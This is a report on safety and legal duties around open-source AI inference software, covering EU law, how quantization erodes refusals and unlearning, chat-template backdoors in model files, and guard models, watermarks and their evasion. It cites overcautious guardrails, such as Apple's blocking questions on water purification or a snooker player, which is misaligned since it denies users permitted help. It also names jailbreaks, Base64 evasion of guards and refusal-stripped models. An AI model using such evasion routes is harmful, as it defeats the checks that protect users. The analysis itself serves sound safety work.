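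Manufacturers' reporting duties began earlier than the rest, on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must also tell the affected users and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A separate article extends some of these duties to stewards, but as the Act is worded, that article applies only from December 2027.

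These duties would not have covered Bleeding Llama, which became public before September and had no known attacks. The rules that begin in 2027 would be more relevant, because they will require a manufacturer that releases a security update to publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and what users should do about it. The manufacturer may delay publication in justified cases to give people time to update, but release notes that never mention the fix would not be enough.

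The Act also requires secure default settings and suitable protection against unauthorised access, depending on the manufacturer's assessment of the risks. That assessment must cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Now that a count has found 175,108 open servers, Ollama would find it hard to argue that it expects people to use its tool only on their own computers.

### When a defect causes damage

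The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine a manufacturer, but it doesn't set out compensation for the people harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for some kinds of harm. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. In a country that misses the deadline, someone suing a company would still have to rely on existing national law, because a directive does not directly bind private parties.

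The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a company builds such software into a product and sells it, the company is also liable for defects in the open-source component. Suppose a company sells a home assistant that runs on a volunteer's runtime, and a malicious model file exploits the runtime to delete the owner's family photographs. The owner could claim against the company but not against the volunteer. The company can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker or by pointing to the runtime's licence, which probably disclaims all responsibility.

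A claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but courts will presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant win compensation. The manufacturer may owe less if the claimant was partly at fault, for example for ignoring an update. The manufacturer would find this harder to argue if it never told users that the update fixed a security hole.

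### A volunteer's runtime, vLLM and Ollama

A volunteer who publishes a runtime and earns nothing from it falls outside both laws. Gerganov was roughly in this position when he first released llama.cpp. Today Hugging Face could count as a steward, since stewards can include businesses that develop and publish open-source software. If Hugging Face made money from llama.cpp itself, it would look more like a manufacturer.

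vLLM shows how several roles can exist around the same code. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts the project, fits the description of a steward and could not be fined. Inferact, the company its core maintainers founded, would be the manufacturer of any commercial engine it sells in the EU. It would have to check the open-source parts it uses, repair vulnerabilities it finds in them, and report those to whoever maintains them. It would also be liable under the directive for defects in its engine that come from vLLM. The foundation probably would not be, as long as it supplies vLLM outside a commercial activity.

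Ollama Inc. is the most likely of the three to be a manufacturer of the free program itself. It publishes the program under its own name and uses it to sell subscriptions to its cloud service, an arrangement that closely resembles the example in the Act's preamble. The company could reply that the local program works without a subscription and that users can switch the cloud features off. No court has settled the question. If Ollama is a manufacturer, it has a reasonable case that its defaults are secure, because the ordinary installation accepts connections only from the local machine, but the Docker command would be much harder to defend.

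Even then, the product liability rules would do little for the likely victims of a flaw such as Bleeding Llama. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A loss of privacy or money is not enough by itself. A company whose customer files and passwords leaked from its Ollama server would have to rely on contract or negligence law instead.

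## Does compressing a model weaken its safety training?

A quantizer can work as its maintainers intended and still change how a model behaves. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and developers usually test that training on the full-precision weights. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people on laptops and phones mostly run 4-bit copies, which a third party often makes with a single command. Few people check whether a copy still refuses the requests that the original refused.

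### How rounding shrinks a model

The simplest quantizers divide the weights into groups and round each group to a grid of evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rule as

Δ = max|*w*| / 2ᴺ⁻¹  and  *Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w* / Δ)

where *N* is the number of bits and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. With 4 bits, the rounded number can be any integer from −8 to 7. Suppose a group has four weights, and the one furthest from zero is −0.80. Then Δ is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

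| Original weight | Weight divided by Δ | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.44 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.04 |

The file keeps only the integers and Δ, and the runtime multiplies each integer by Δ to restore approximate weights. With 8 bits, Δ would be 0.00625 and the error would be at most about 0.003.

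Real quantizers are more elaborate. A common 4-bit format groups weights in sets of 64 and takes 4.5 bits per weight once the scales are included. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text through the model, then choose rounded values that change its output as little as possible. llama.cpp has its own formats, such as the 4-bit Q4_K_M and the 8-bit Q8_0.

### Why refusals can change when ability doesn't

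Tests of general ability average over many questions, and on most of them a capable model scores the right answer far above the alternatives, so rounding errors from compression rarely change its answer. A refusal can depend on a much smaller gap, because the first few tokens of the reply largely settle whether the model refuses. If the token that begins a refusal scores 2.0 and the one that begins a helpful answer scores 1.9, an error of 0.2 in either score can reverse their order.

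Kaya compared three small models, of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with their 4-bit copies. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. By contrast, the copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer of 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) than the original did, 34.8% against 45.0%. However, it also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The third model showed no significant change.

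Kaya tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect by adding random errors as large as the real ones. Their effects averaged close to zero. Adding the real errors with their signs reversed moved the estimated effect in the opposite direction. The change in refusals therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between models and quantizers. Q4_K_M, for example, did not shift refusals in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. With errors only half the real size, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points, although its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. A publisher who checks only that ability could easily miss the difference.

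The refusal mechanism seems to survive compression. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that refusal still depends on a single direction in a compressed model's internal activity, even when the model has become less safe. That is reassuring for anyone who hopes to repair a compressed model, but finding the mechanism intact doesn't prove that the model will refuse.

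### How much safety do models lose?

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025), an early broad comparison, found that every method it tested weakened safety in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Some of its headline figures compare the original and compressed models under different sampling settings, which exaggerates the loss. Averaged over the six settings used for both versions, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate from 25% to 36% for Llama-2 and from 10% to 16% for Gemma. The 8-bit versions did almost as badly, which most later studies did not find.

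Some of the other methods that Chen and colleagues tested train the model further as part of quantization, so the choice of training examples also affects safety. When they used ten harmful examples, the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2 rose as high as 85%. Harmless examples also weakened the model's safety training, but much less.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for safety losses that an ordinary quality check would miss. The study covers 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while answer quality stayed about the same or improved. The table shows where these drops occurred.

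| Format | Bits (nominal) | Versions tested | Versions with a hidden loss of refusals | Largest change in refusals, either way (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is based on an AI judge's verdicts on refusals, which is a different measure from the one used for the 12 to 68 points. On both measures, llama.cpp's formats at 4 bits or more do better than AWQ and GPTQ.

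Other studies found that AWQ did little to weaken safety. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models and collected about 322,000 responses. AWQ at 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lower for seven of the nine. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety training before compression. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of harmful English prompts at full precision and 93.7% after AWQ. Chen and colleagues had found a loss with the same model and method, but they deliberately used sampling settings that make refusals easier to break.

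Precision explains part of the disagreement. Going below 4 bits usually harms safety. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate of Llama-2 under AWQ rose from 17% at 4 bits to 30% at 3 bits and 39% at 2 bits. Most researchers found 8 bits much safer. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a reasoning model's safety score fell from 40% to 10% at 4 bits, but 8-bit versions lost only 3 to 7%.

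The effect may also depend on the model's size. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantization raised the attack success rate by 3.0 to 4.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered it slightly for a 13-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and most of this research covers models far smaller than the best open-weight models of late 2026.

No compression method is best at preserving safety in every model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that a 4-bit method called QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers at 93% but cut Mistral-7B's from 85% to 76%. Another method, AWQ, preserved safety better than QUIK on Mistral but worse on Llama.

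They also tested a copy of Llama whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. Only 63% of its answers were safe, compared with 84% for the worst 4-bit version of Llama. Someone who wants a model without refusals can download one, so accidental losses from quantization probably add little to deliberate misuse. Those losses matter more to people who expect the safety training to work, such as the housing charity that offers its tenants a chatbot.

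Refusals are also only one aspect of safety. *Attestable Audits* (2025) found toxic language in about 2% of responses whether models were compressed to 2, 4 or 8 bits. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, reports that compressed models passed the usual refusal tests, but roughly a quarter of their answers to open questions contained unprompted stereotypes. That rate hardly varied with the level of compression, so the finding is better evidence that the usual tests are too narrow than that compression causes stereotyping.

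### Knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes train a model to forget something, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, because retraining it from scratch would cost too much. This is called unlearning. Most methods change the weights very little to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, and quantization can erase such small changes.

In the worked example, suppose unlearning moves the weight from 0.31 to 0.33. At 4 bits, both values round to 3 steps of 0.10, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits, they round to 50 and 53 steps of 0.00625, so the change survives.

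Zhang and colleagues tested this on models trained to forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, they kept 83%. At 8 bits, the results stayed close to those at full precision.

Later work confirms the effect, but its size varies. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), retained knowledge of the news articles rose from about 13% to 54%. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge returned with every method that relies on ordinary training updates, but only by 0.06 to 0.07 on the paper's scale.

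Developers can make unlearning more durable by changing fewer parts of the model by larger amounts. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with one method, the 4-bit model's score for reciting the books fell from 76 to 16, but its score on related material it was meant to retain also fell, from 51 to 36. The developer has to make that trade-off, because the author of a quantizer can't tell from the weights what the developer tried to remove. A developer who knows that most people will run a 4-bit copy has little excuse for testing only the full-precision version.

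These effects are all accidental, but Egashira and colleagues, whom Kaya cites, have shown that someone can also deliberately prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only once it is quantized.

### The chat template in the file

A GGUF file contains both the model's weights and its chat template, the script that formats the conversation, so anyone who repackages a model can change its behaviour without altering the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a mismatched template made models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. A publisher could cause this by mistake. The paper also shows that a malicious publisher can use a template to add hidden instructions.

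Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. Developers typically release only full-precision weights and leave compressed versions to the community, so users have to trust whoever made the version they download. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a remedy when the paper came out.

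Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. A publisher or user can compare the template in the file with the developer's original. Some differences will be legitimate, such as a company's own instructions, so a hub that blocked every changed template would block many harmless files. But the 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough for a hub to review.

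### What the quantizer's author and the publisher could do

Maintainers of a quantizer don't know which models people will compress with it, and researchers haven't found a format that is safe for all of them. Maintainers therefore can't reasonably promise that a compressed model will be as safe as the original. But they can test each new format on a few popular models, publish the results, and warn users who choose 2 or 3 bits.

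The publisher of a quantized model knows much more, having chosen the model, the format, any sample text and the template. Whether or not EU law counts the publisher as the model's provider, they are best placed to compare the finished copy with the original before others download it.

A useful test would give the original and compressed models the same harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The publisher should compare overall refusal rates rather than single answers, because in Kaya's experiments even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same. Kaya's 400 jailbreaks were enough to detect a drop of 10.3 points, with a margin of about 4 points either way, but a test of that size could miss a small drop.

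Auditing a small model seems to take little computing. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes an audit that takes 35 minutes, so someone who publishes ten versions of a model would need about six hours of computing. Kadadekar proposes a first step that takes less, checking whether the model's refusals still open with their usual wording. This check flagged all ten of the worrying versions and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed ones, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same versions, so it may do worse on others. For the largest models, a volunteer may lack the resources even to run the original for comparison.

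If a test shows a loss, the publisher can choose another format or try to repair the copy. Chen and colleagues cut one 4-bit model's attack success rate from 42% to under 2% with about an hour of extra training on a GPU. They also tried keeping the weights most important for safety at 16 bits, which needs no training. But their usual setting treats 60% of the weights as important, so the model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose much of the benefit of compression.

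Documentation takes even less effort. A model's page could name the exact original model, the quantization method, the precision, any sample text used and any change to the template, and state which safety tests the publisher ran, if any. A quantizer could fill in much of this automatically. Ferrara argues that safety evaluations should also name the precision of the model tested, and found that nominal labels understated the compression of some models by a factor of 3 to 14. However, a label helps only if someone reads it, which the charity might do but its tenants never will.

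Publishers can't test every configuration, because the person who runs the model chooses some of the settings. A serving tool can also compress the KV cache, the working memory that holds the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that this removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals while barely affecting its ability to predict text. Only the serving tool's maintainers and operators can test for this effect.

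Many people also quantize models themselves, so they have no publisher to rely on. If llama.cpp's maintainers included a short refusal test with their quantizer, those people could run it, and publishers could use it as a common standard instead of each designing their own. Users could skip the test, but those who want the compressed model to behave like the original would have no reason to.

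## Where in the software could a safeguard sit, and what would it cost?

An inference tool can at best preserve the refusals that a developer trained into a model, but it could also add its own safeguards, meaning technical measures to prevent, detect or trace harmful use. It could check the model file when loading it, put standing instructions before the conversation, screen the prompt, watermark the generated text, screen the output or keep a log. The software has different information at each point, so a measure that catches tampered files may do nothing about fraud.

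### Checking the model file

When the runtime loads a model, it has only the file to check. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with a list of known hashes. Ollama already does this to confirm that a download matches its catalogue. A digital signature also proves who published the file. Hashing a 5-gigabyte file takes seconds, so most of the work is organisational, because publishers have to protect their signing keys and someone has to decide which publishers to trust.

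These checks protect users from tampering, such as changes to the chat template after the developer released the model. They don't show that a model is safe, because a careless publisher can sign a copy that no longer refuses many of the requests the original refused.

A runtime could also check each file's hash against a blocklist and refuse any matches, for example LoRAs that reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims. False alarms would be extremely rare, since two different files practically never share a hash. But saving the same model at another precision changes its hash, so the blocklist would miss the new copy. An allowlist, which admits only approved models, would shut out most of the millions of models on Hugging Face, nearly all of them harmless.

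### A default system prompt

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the chat template places before the user's first message. Maintainers could supply a default system prompt that tells the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. The software itself detects nothing, so this safeguard depends on how well the model follows instructions. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) recommends safety instructions to app developers but says they are "not bulletproof".

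Default system prompts add very little overhead. A 200-token instruction takes up about 5% of the 4,096 tokens that Apple's on-device model could handle in early 2026. However, most applications supply their own system prompt, which usually replaces the default. A model that has been modified to stop refusing requests will also probably ignore an instruction to refuse. System prompts are more useful against accidental harm. A housing charity could tell its chatbot to refer any tenant facing eviction to an adviser, but llama.cpp's maintainers could not have written that instruction for it.

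### A classifier on the prompt

A guard model is a classifier, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. A serving tool can run one on each prompt and reject those labelled unsafe before the main model runs. This addresses recognisably harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. *DiffGuard* (2024) applies the same idea to image models by checking the text prompt instead of the image.

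In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and on answers from four models. They scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. The table shows seven of the results, with the memory each guard's weights need at 16 bits.

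| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Memory (GB) | F1 on prompts | F1 on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 68.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 | 1.2 | 88.2 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 2 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 4 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 14 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| PolyGuard | 8 | 16 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 16 | 88.3 | 86.1 |

A guard model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. When classifying prompts, the smallest YuFeng-XGuard does as well as the version with 13 times as many parameters and far better than ShieldGemma. Rankings also change with the test, and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) calls off-the-shelf guards unreliable across tasks. Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three large language models, so some of the guards' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

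The best guard on prompts, the larger PolyGuard, missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones. False alarm rates in other evaluations range from about 1% to 14%:

- *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) gives figures for two guards that wrongly flagged 475 and 500 of 3,599 harmless texts, about 13 to 14%, and missed 12 to 13% of the harmful ones.
- *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports that different versions of its guard blocked 3.69 to 5.05% of ordinary text requests.
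- *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and 2.2% of a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals.

### What a guard costs on a home computer

Suppose someone runs a model with 8 billion parameters on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes 4.5 gigabytes. A conversation of about 8,000 tokens needs roughly another gigabyte, and the runtime perhaps half a gigabyte, which leaves about 2 gigabytes. The small YuFeng-XGuard needs 1.2 gigabytes for its weights and about 0.2 for the text it is checking, so it just fits. The larger PolyGuard would need at least 4.5 gigabytes, even at 4 bits per weight. To run PolyGuard too, the user would have to buy a card with more memory or let the runtime move part of a model into main memory, which would make that model much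 slower.

The delay is usually small. *SentGuard* (2026) measured 36 milliseconds per check for its own guard. If the small guard took as long, checking the prompt and the finished answer once each would add 72 milliseconds, or 1.4%, to the 5 seconds the main model might take to write a 300-token answer. An even simpler classifier, in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), needed about 38 milliseconds on an older data-centre card, though 1% of its requests took nearly 300 milliseconds or more.

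False alarms are the bigger problem, because nearly all requests are harmless. If a share *p* of prompts is harmful, and the guard misses a share *m* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Nobody knows *p* for local models. The table assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and shows what would happen with a million prompts.

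| Error rates used | Harmful prompts caught (of 1,000) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 999,000) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B in TRACE | 904 | 91,009 | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard on AlpacaEval, assuming it misses nothing | 1,000 | 13,686 | 6.8% |

Someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would get four or five false alarms daily at PolyGuard's rate and about two every three days at Llama Guard's. The second row is also a favorable case, because most of the Llama Guard versions that Wu and colleagues tested missed far more than they wrongly flagged.

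A guard as sensitive as PolyGuard could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless prompts if at least half its alarms were to be correct. JBShield, one detector in *HE-Guardrail*, achieved 0.06%, but *HE-Guardrail* attributes this to more permissive rules, which also let more attacks through. With error rates like these, a tool could reasonably show a warning that the user can dismiss, but blocking every flagged prompt would mostly stop people who had done nothing wrong.

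### A watermark in the text

A watermark biases the runtime's random choice of tokens in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect (Raschka, 2026). The best-known open implementation is Google DeepMind's SynthID Text, which was added to Transformers in October 2024. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) explains that SynthID Text works with any language model in the library without changing the weights.

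A simplified version shows how it works:

1. The runtime draws two candidate tokens instead of one.
2. It uses the key and the few tokens before them to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look random.
3. It keeps the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie.

In ordinary text, about half the tokens would score 1. With the watermark, the expected share is

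1/2 + (1 − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²) / 4

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, and the part in brackets is the chance that the two candidates differ. If the model gives one token 73% and another 27%, the share rises to 60%. If it is 99% sure of one token, as it might be when naming a capital city, the share is only 50.5%. That is why the watermark is weaker on factual answers.

The detector recomputes the scores and looks for a share too high to be chance. Suppose watermarked text has an expected share of 60%, and the detector flags any 400-token text with a share above 57.5%. It would wrongly flag roughly one ordinary text in 700 and miss about one watermarked text in six. With 100 tokens and the same false alarm rate, it would miss more than 80% of watermarked texts. SynthID gets much more evidence from each token by scoring candidates in a knockout tournament with many rounds. Hugging Face recommends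 20 to 30 keys, one for each round. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind considers three sentences enough for the technique to work.

Editing weakens the watermark. In the usual configuration, each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one word can change five or more scores. Hugging Face reports that the watermark survives cropping and light paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that averaging the scores makes the detector vulnerable to an attack that adds rounds to the tournament, and they built such an attack that defeats the detector.

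For software that people run themselves, managing the watermarking key is a bigger problem than the extra computation. If llama.cpp gave every user the same key, anyone could read it in the source code and use it to watermark text that a person had written. With private keys, a newspaper checking a suspicious article would not know which one to try. Each configuration also needs a trained detector, for which Hugging Face recommends at least 10,000 examples. Watermarking suits a company that generates text and checks it later, and some companies will want to use it to meet the EU's duty to mark AI output. Transformers leaves it off unless the programmer supplies a configuration.

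A watermark could help expose a disinformation campaign if the people running it left the watermark on, but it does nothing against malware, because malware doesn't depend on deceiving anyone about who wrote the code.

### A classifier on the output

A check on the output can catch harm that isn't evident from the prompt. A harmless-sounding prompt can still produce an abusive picture if the user has loaded a LoRA made for that purpose.

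Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image models, has included such a check since 2022. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* describes it as a module that estimates whether an image could be offensive or harmful. The checker uses CLIP, a model that represents images and words as comparable lists of numbers. If the image's numbers are too close to those for a forbidden concept, the library returns a black image. Boykis (2022) discusses an early study in which researchers tried to bypass the checker. Only some models' pipelines in Diffusers include it, and the pipeline for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, came without one.

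Some operators add a filter themselves. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the hosting company turns on a checker when people use SDXL or Flux, another image model, through its website. The company admits that the checker can be too restrictive. The AI Horde is a network of volunteers whose computers generate text and images for strangers. Its developer kit has default rules that censor sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, according to horde-sdk's *safety* page. The volunteers have reason to want such a filter, since they don't choose the prompts their machines run.

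Chat programs show text as the model produces it, so a check at the end comes after the user has read the answer. Checking during generation is less accurate, by about two points in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and can add delay. In *SentGuard*'s test, 16 checks added 576 milliseconds when the model waited for each one, but very little when the guard model checked one passage while the main model wrote the next. A home user would probably save less time this way, because both models would share one graphics card.

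*PGuard* scores text as the main model reads and writes it, using a small classifier attached to that model's internal activity instead of a second language model. Its developers connected it to SGLang without changing SGLang's code, and in November 2026 they were working on a version for vLLM. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it increased total running time by 0.82% to 2.26%. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. It passes the scores to the application, which can report the problem, stop the answer or redirect it.

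That makes it attractive for a company running one large model on SGLang. It suits llama.cpp less well, because the classifier must be trained on a particular model's internal activity, and llama.cpp runs many models. A separate guard can check text from any of them.

Output guards still make many mistakes. The larger YuFeng-XGuard, the best in Wu and colleagues' test, missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones. When the request was disguised in a simple code such as Base64, its F1 on final answers fell from 86 to 35. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the 18 guards in the test did worse on that reasoning than on the answers. A model may describe how to smuggle something past airport security in its reasoning and then refuse to answer, so a tool that displays the reasoning would have to screen it too.

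### A local log

A log can record every prompt and output, along with the time and the model used. It doesn't prevent harm, but it can help someone find out afterwards what happened. If a tenant complains that a charity's chatbot gave harmful advice, the charity can look up the answer and check whether others received the same one.

At 4 kilobytes per exchange, a log of 100 exchanges a day would take up only about 146 megabytes a year. The bigger problem is privacy, which is often why people chose a local model. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, points out that lawyers worry about cloud services recording confidential material, and that a leak could even cause a client to lose legal privilege. A log on the lawyer's own machine is safer than one at a cloud company, but a thief or a flaw in the software could still expose it.

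On a home computer, anyone who misuses the model can also delete the log. Sending a copy to the maintainers would solve that problem but would turn a private tool into a monitored service. Logging therefore makes sense as an option for organisations, which are accountable to employees or customers, but much less sense as a default for everyone.

### Apple's built-in guardrails

In Apple's case, one company controls the model, the runtime and the operating system. Since 2025, its Foundation Models framework has let app developers use a language model of about 3 billion parameters on the user's device. Apple's guardrails check both the model's input and its output, but Apple still tells developers that they are responsible for what their apps do.

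The early guardrails blocked a lot of harmless material. In an Apple forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer reported that more than half of the prompts for a camping app failed, including questions about purifying water. Another found that a test version blocked a question about the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor. An Apple engineer apologised and suggested a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news. Complaints from annoyed developers don't give a reliable error rate.

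Apple released improved guardrails in February 2026, according to its *Foundation Models updates*, and promised further improvements in June. But in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer using a test version of iOS 27 reports that the framework blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a question about a professional snooker player. The permissive setting fixed this for plain text but not for the structured answers that the app needed.

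Apple is also opening up the framework. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) announced that developers could use it with almost any language model and that Apple would make the framework's core open source. Apple's documentation describes the guardrails as part of its own model, so an app that switches to another model apparently has to provide its own guardrails. Mattt's *AnyLanguageModel 1.0* (2026) describes a package that makes switching easy, letting developers change one line of an app and then run open-weight models through llama.cpp.

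### What the software cannot know

Better classifiers could fix some of these mistakes. When programmers talk about killing a process, they mean stopping a program, and the rest of the sentence usually makes that clear. A guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged only 4.8% of harmless prompts that contained such alarming words.

Other cases depend on who sent the request and why, and the software has only the text. A request for a script that finds and encrypts every document on a computer could come from someone writing backup software or from ransomware like PromptLock. A question about how much of a medicine would kill an adult could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. Refusing can also cause harm. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer describes an app that asks Apple's model whether a user seems to be in deep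 distress, so that it can offer crisis support. The guardrails often block the request, and the user gets no help.

An image classifier can't detect consent either. It can recognise nudity, and perhaps a famous face, but a picture of an adult can look the same whether or not that person agreed to it. A tool could make users tick a box to confirm consent, but an abuser would tick it too. Sokhansanj argues that authorities could tell harmful deepfakes from legitimate private uses only by monitoring people's computers, which would be impractical and would violate their rights.

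Operators of hosted services don't know their users' intentions either, but they can check an account's history and notice when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. A runtime could check earlier conversations only if it stored them, and a user could avoid the check by deleting them.

Sexual images of children are different because neither consent nor a good purpose makes generating them acceptable, so a classifier would not need to identify the user. It would still have to estimate age from appearance, which is hard with young-looking adults and drawn characters. Few organisations are legally allowed to hold the images needed to train and test it.

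## What is a safeguard worth when the user can change the code?

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would run on a computer its user controls. Anyone who uses an open-source tool may read and change the code that performs a check, then run the changed version. Most people lack the skill, but one skilled person is enough, because the licence lets that person publish a fork without the check for others to download. If so, a safeguard in llama.cpp or ComfyUI would annoy honest users without stopping anyone who means harm.

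People have already removed safeguards built into models. Sokhansanj cites researchers who stripped nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj prompted several models for material about violently overthrowing a government. Most of those running on a laptop refused, but one gave explicit instructions for attacks on buildings and mass killings. Someone had already removed that model's refusals and uploaded it to Hugging Face, so Sokhansanj only had to download it. Removing a check from a runtime would take even less work, because it wouldn't require retraining a model.

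### How much can a default achieve?

Defenders of safeguards reply that many people never change their software's defaults, and that a refusal may be enough to stop a teenager who is acting on impulse. Maintainers can also make the official version more attractive than any fork, because they publish the easy installer, the newest features and the security fixes, which whoever maintains a fork has to keep copying.

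How people treat security settings only partly supports this reply. Users kept safetensors, but many changed Ollama's private default when it got in their way. Misusers may do the same with a filter, since it is meant to obstruct them.

The benefit also depends on what one counts. Suppose 100 people want to use a program to make sexual deepfakes. Ninety are casual users who would each make five images of one person. The other ten are determined and would each make 500 images of ten people. A new filter stops all the casual users and none of the determined ones.

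| | People making images | Images | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 90 | 450 | 90 |
| Determined users | 10 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share the filter prevents | 90% | 8% | 47% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a filter can spare almost half the victims even if it fails against every determined user and barely reduces the number of images. A filter would do less against malware, because one capable attacker can harm thousands of people.

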